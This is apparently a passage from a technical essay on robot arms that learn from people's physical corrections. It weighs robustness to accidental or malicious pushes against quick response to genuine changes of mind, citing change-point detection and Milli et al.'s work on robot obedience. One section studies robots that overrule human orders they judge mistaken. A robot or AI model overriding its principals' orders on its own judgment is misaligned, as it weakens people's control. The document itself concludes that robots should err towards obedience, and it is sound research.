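Noise can also cause harm. With L = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, b is 1. If people have taught the arm a laptop weight of 0.7, the noisy weight is negative about 25% of the time, and the arm then steers towards laptops even without an attack. With ε = 1, this happens less than 0.1% of the time, but one attacker can then raise a probability from 1% to 2.7%. If one person can influence ten weights at once, each weight needs ten times as much noise for the same overall guarantee. If the designer wants to limit influence and does not need to keep contributions secret, it is safer to clip each person's total and leave out the noise.

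## Robustness against responsiveness

Limits on corrections also slow down people who have changed their minds. Losey and colleagues note that what someone wants from a robot can change from one day to the next. Suppose the owner of a robot arm has taught it to pass fairly close to a laptop, and then a spilled drink ruins the laptop. The next morning, the owner pushes the arm much further away from the replacement. The arm now has a long record of consistent corrections and one that contradicts them, just as it would if somebody had stumbled against it. A rule that uses only this record must treat both cases alike, so any protection against the stumble also delays the arm's response to the owner.

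### How long a genuine change takes

If no update can move a weight by more than ηB, a change of size D takes at least

D/(ηB)

corrections. This is also the length of the shortest harmful run of bad corrections, so the owner needs at least ten pushes to undo the careless visitor's ten. Halving B doubles both numbers.

The cap on the length of ΔΦ works the same way. Someone who wants the cup much further from the laptop and slightly lower might make a deliberate push of (15, −4), the mirror image of the accidental shove. This raises the laptop weight by 1.5 without a cap, but by only 0.29 with a cap of 3. A harder push in the same direction would have no more effect, so the person has to push six times to get at least the uncapped change.

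The delay depends on the safeguard and on how much the person's wishes have changed. The table shows how many corrections the learner needs to cover 90% of the distance to the new value under the fixed-step rule with η = 0.1. It assumes that every correction points exactly to the new value.

| Size of the change | No safeguard | Clipped at 1 | Smooth multiplier, c = 2 | Cut-off at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
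| 1 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 22 |
| 5 | 22 | 47 | 54 | Never |
| 10 | 22 | 90 | 148 | Never |

Small changes of mind add almost no delay. For large ones, the delay grows in proportion to the size of the change under clipping, and roughly with its square under the smooth multiplier.

### A learner that is confidently wrong

The last column of the table shows the worst case for redescending weights. If the laptop weight is 0.5 and the owner now wants 5.5, every correction has a residual of 5. The cut-off gives each correction zero influence, so repeating it has no effect. Someone who knew the rule could raise the laptop weight in steps smaller than 3, but an attacker is more likely than an owner to know the rule.

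A Kalman filter adds some uncertainty before each measurement to allow for drift. In the filter of Duran-Martin and colleagues, this uncertainty grows while the filter ignores people's corrections. The growth doesn't lead the cut-off version to accept corrections again, because its test for ignoring a correction compares the misfit only with the usual measurement error.

A designer can fix this by comparing the misfit with the total uncertainty of the prediction, which includes the uncertainty about the weight. Suppose the measurement error has a variance of 1, the filter rejects anything more than three standard deviations away, and the variance of the estimate starts near zero. The filter then accepts a misfit of 5 once the total variance reaches (5/3)² ≈ 2.8. If drift adds 0.1 to the variance per correction, this takes 18 ignored corrections, and the next one moves the estimate almost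 two-thirds of the way to the new value. If drift adds 0.01 per correction, it takes 178 ignored corrections.

A minimum weight also prevents lock-in, but it can remove the bound on influence. If w never falls below 0.1, the learner with the cut-off covers 90% of the change of 5 in 68 corrections, but a typing error of 1,000 moves the estimate by about 10. Setting a minimum for the pull, the product of weight and residual, is safer. With a minimum pull of 0.2, no outlier moves the estimate by more than 0.02, though the owner needs 100 corrections before the residual falls to 3 and learning resumes at full speed.

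Asking the person is usually quicker. Suppose a surprising push has a 25% chance of reflecting a real change, and people answer "Should I always stay this far from laptops?" correctly 95% of the time. A yes raises the probability of a real change to 86%, and a no lowers it to under 2%. The question offers little protection against an attacker, who will say yes. A robot that asks after every push would also soon become annoying.

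### Telling a change from an error by its persistence

If asking isn't practical, the robot can wait for more corrections. Corrections after an accidental knock usually fit the old objective, while those after a change of mind keep fitting a new one. Online change-point detection is the statistical task of finding such changes as the data arrive.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. At every step, the current run either continues or ends, with a small prior probability h of ending. The method keeps a separate estimate for each possible run length, based only on the data in that run. A run length becomes more probable when its estimate predicts the next observation well.

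The standard method misclassifies outliers as changes. Suppose the established estimate predicts corrections with a standard deviation of 1, while a fresh start, which assumes very little, predicts them with a standard deviation of 5.1. Let h be 1%. A correction 5 away from the established prediction is about 33,000 times as probable under the fresh start, so the method assigns a 99.7% probability to the person having changed their mind, even if they only stumbled.

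Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, replace the probability density f of each observation with

exp(f^β/β − C)

where β is a small positive number and C depends only on how spread out the prediction is. As f approaches zero, this expression approaches e^(−C) instead of zero, so a single outlier cannot make the old run look impossible. The table applies both methods to the example, with β = 0.15.

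| Misfit of one correction | Probability of a change, standard method | Probability of a change, robust method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 25% |
| 7 | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 1% |

With these settings, no single correction can raise the robust probability above about 35%. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, for linear regression models whose predictions are not extremely precise, a designer can always choose the settings so that one observation never makes a change the more likely explanation.

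After a first misfit of 5, a second correction that points to the same new value raises the robust probability from 25% to 97%, so the owner has to push twice to change the objective. If the second correction fits the old weights instead, the probability falls back to about 1%, so a stumble does almost no lasting harm.

On real data, the robust method greatly reduced false alarms. Knoblauch and colleagues used measurements from drilling a well, where lasting changes mark new layers of rock and outliers mark brief events. When the standard method flagged a change every time the most likely run length fell to zero, more than 90% of the changes it flagged were false. With a more careful reading of its output, over 40% were still false. The robust version flagged no outliers as changes. On air-pollution data from 29 stations in London, it found only one change, when the city introduced its congestion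 charge.

### Measured delays and false alarms

In *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) developed a version that runs about ten times faster. They measured its delay on simulated series of 600 observations with six changes and 2% outliers.

| | Standard method | Robust method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were real changes | 60% | 91% |
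| Share of real changes detected | 83% | 88% |
| Average delay, in observations | 1.05 | 1.64 |

The average delay was about 0.6 observations longer with the robust method, but with only ten simulated series the difference could be chance, and Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness caused no delay. Even if it is real, the difference is a small drawback given far fewer false alarms. However, one of the method's settings came from a fit to the complete dataset, which a robot learning from its first few corrections would not have.

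Delays matter only in relation to false alarms, because a system that raises an alarm after every observation has no delay. *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) therefore describes a standard way to compare detectors, which is to fix the probability of a false alarm and then minimise the average delay. A simple detector that announces a change after k surprising corrections in a row that point the same way shows how the two are related. Suppose each correction independently has a one-in-five chance of being bad and, in the worst case, the bad ones all point the same way.

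| Corrections required in a row | Average number of corrections before a false alarm | Average number needed after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 155 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 10.3 |

Requiring five corrections in a row instead of two makes the owner wait less than four times as long but makes false alarms 130 times rarer. This is a much better tradeoff than clipping, which requires an extra push from the owner for every extra bad push the arm can withstand. The advantage depends on errors being independent, and a visitor who pushes the arm five times in one afternoon would trigger the alarm. The robot can reduce this risk by counting only corrections from separate occasions, but the owner then has to wait longer.

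No detector can entirely avoid the trade-off between robustness and responsiveness. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) proves that when the data contain outliers and extreme noise, any method with a given false-alarm probability has a minimum detection delay. A detector built from the median and a robust average comes close to this minimum.

### Learning again after a change

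After detecting a change, the learner has to decide how much to forget. A full reset returns to the prior and throws away everything the person has taught, including what is still right. In a 2025 thesis, Duran-Martin proposes a gentler method that keeps a single run length. If p is the probability that the current run continues, the new starting point is

estimate: p × current estimate + (1 − p) × prior estimate

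variance: p² × current variance + (1 − p²) × prior variance

The method resets completely only if p falls below a threshold. Suppose the laptop weight is 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If p is 0.8, the weight restarts at 0.8 with a variance of 0.37. With an error variance of 1, the next correction then moves the weight 27% of the way to the value it indicates, up from 1%. A drop in p to 0.8 therefore makes the learner much more responsive while preserving most of the learned weight. However, a stumble can cause the same drop, and the weight then loses a fifth of its value before the learner processes the push.

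Duran-Martin tested the new method on hourly electricity demand, whose daily pattern changed abruptly in March 2020, around the start of Covid lockdowns. The new method and a simple filter that adds uncertainty at every step adapted fastest. A run-length method with full resets had reset about twice a day before the change, but it failed to reset afterward and adapted slowly. The thesis plots these results but doesn't give the delays in hours.

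In another experiment in the thesis, the method that predicted best detected far fewer changes than had occurred, while a method that counted the changes more accurately made worse predictions. A robot's designer should therefore judge a detector by how well the arm behaves afterwards.

Duran-Martin also combined run lengths with the weighted filter, using simulated data with heavy-tailed noise and a 1% chance of a change at each step. Without the weights, the run-length method kept treating outliers as changes and resetting. A filter that assumed no changes did better until the first change, then much worse. The combination had the lowest error over 30 runs. Its error rose as fast as the others' after a change but soon fell again, so the weights prevented false resets while still letting the learner adapt to real changes.

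### Yielding to a push without learning from it

A robot can obey a push without learning from it. An arm under impedance control gives way at once even if its step size is zero. Losey and colleagues list other immediate responses from earlier research that also leave the objective unchanged, such as stopping, becoming less stiff, moving in the direction of the force or changing the timing of the planned path.

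A designer can therefore limit learning strictly without making the arm resist people. The arm yields fully to the first push, and only the lasting change to its weights waits for confirmation. But the arm returns to its old path when the person lets go, so someone who really has changed their mind must keep pushing. As a compromise, the arm could follow the corrected objective until the end of the current task and keep it for later tasks only if the person makes a similar correction again, so that a stumble spoils at most one task.

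Likewise, a stop command should take effect at once, however poorly it fits the robot's predictions, and it need not change the objective. If someone stops the arm because the phone is ringing, the stop is not evidence that the arm was too close to the laptop.

### When obedience serves people worse

Yielding at once to a correction is not always in the person's interest. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

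In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows the weights θ. Better orders are exponentially more likely, as in the earlier model of corrections. The researchers measure the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the average extra reward it earns over always obeying.

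They prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one if it acts on the mean of its belief about θ, given all the orders so far. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, the first robot uses earlier orders to recognise when a later one is probably a mistake. As it learns, it increasingly follows only the orders that are best. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the longer it takes to appear, because the orders are less informative.

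When a person chooses between two actions and the better one is worth d more, the logistic model predicts that they order the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^d). A robot that always obeys therefore loses d/(1 + e^d) on average, which is the most it could gain by disobeying. This is 0.24 when d = 2 and never exceeds 0.28, because people rarely make mistakes when d is large. A robot that wrongly overrules an order loses the full d, which has no upper limit. Disobedience therefore offers a modest gain in this case and risks a large loss if the robot's model is wrong.

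The model is most dangerously wrong when it lacks a feature that the person cares about, so it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, which had ten actions and ten features, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed too often, but still did better than the always-obedient robot.

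In some models, no weights can explain a reasonable instruction. Suppose three paths pass the laptop at 10, 20 and 30 centimetres and are otherwise identical. If the reward is a weight times the distance, a positive weight favours the 30-centimetre path and a negative one favours the 10-centimetre path. A robot that acts on its estimate will never prefer the 20-centimetre path, however often someone asks for it. This is another form of lock-in, which changing the step size or cap cannot fix.

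Milli and colleagues show that a robot using the weights that best explain the person's orders, without a prior, follows the first order whenever some reasonably sized weights would make the ordered action the best one. With a prior, it may refuse. Without a prior, misjudging how error-prone the person is also doesn't change the robot's actions, because that mistake only rescales the weights. A strong prior thus protects against bad orders but makes the robot less obedient at the start, when it knows least.

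Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't.

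The theory assumes that each decision is independent of the next and that the person means well. The researchers acknowledge that real people also make systematic mistakes. They advise aiming eventually for robots that judge when to follow orders, but making sure for now that robots err towards obedience. For a robot arm, that supports yielding to a correction immediately but learning from it cautiously.

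### Who waits longest

The delays mainly affect people whose wishes are unusual or have changed a lot. Suppose 95 of an arm's 100 users need two corrections each, and the other five want a laptop weight that differs by 5 from the learned one. According to the earlier table, clipping increases the number of corrections each of these five needs from 22 to 47. The average over all users rises only from 3.0 to 4.3, so a designer who looks only at the average will underestimate the harm.

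The average can even improve because people give up. If the five users stop after five pushes each, the average falls to 2.2, and the arm seems to need less correction than it did without the safeguard. Designers should therefore look at the users who need the most corrections and find out whether people stopped because they were satisfied.

Better predictions don't necessarily help this group, since StROL's tests with changing preferences covered only preferences that its prior already made likely. The impossibility result for unknown corruption implies that more protection must also worsen performance when nobody attacks, though the designer can still influence who is affected.

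One option is to keep a separate set of weights for each person and apply the strictest limits only to the weights that users share. A wheelchair user's corrections could then count fully whenever the arm works for that user, even if they barely affect how it works for others. This requires the arm to recognise who is using it, and it leaves open what to do when two people share a desk.

Another option is to let the arm become more cautious quickly and less cautious slowly. If the rule allows a residual of 1 away from the laptop but only 0.5 towards it, the owner who has just lost a laptop waits half as long for the arm to adjust as the visitor who wants to reverse the change. But this also biases the arm towards caution. If half of all corrections point 1 above the right weight and half point 1 below it, the arm settles 0.5 too high.
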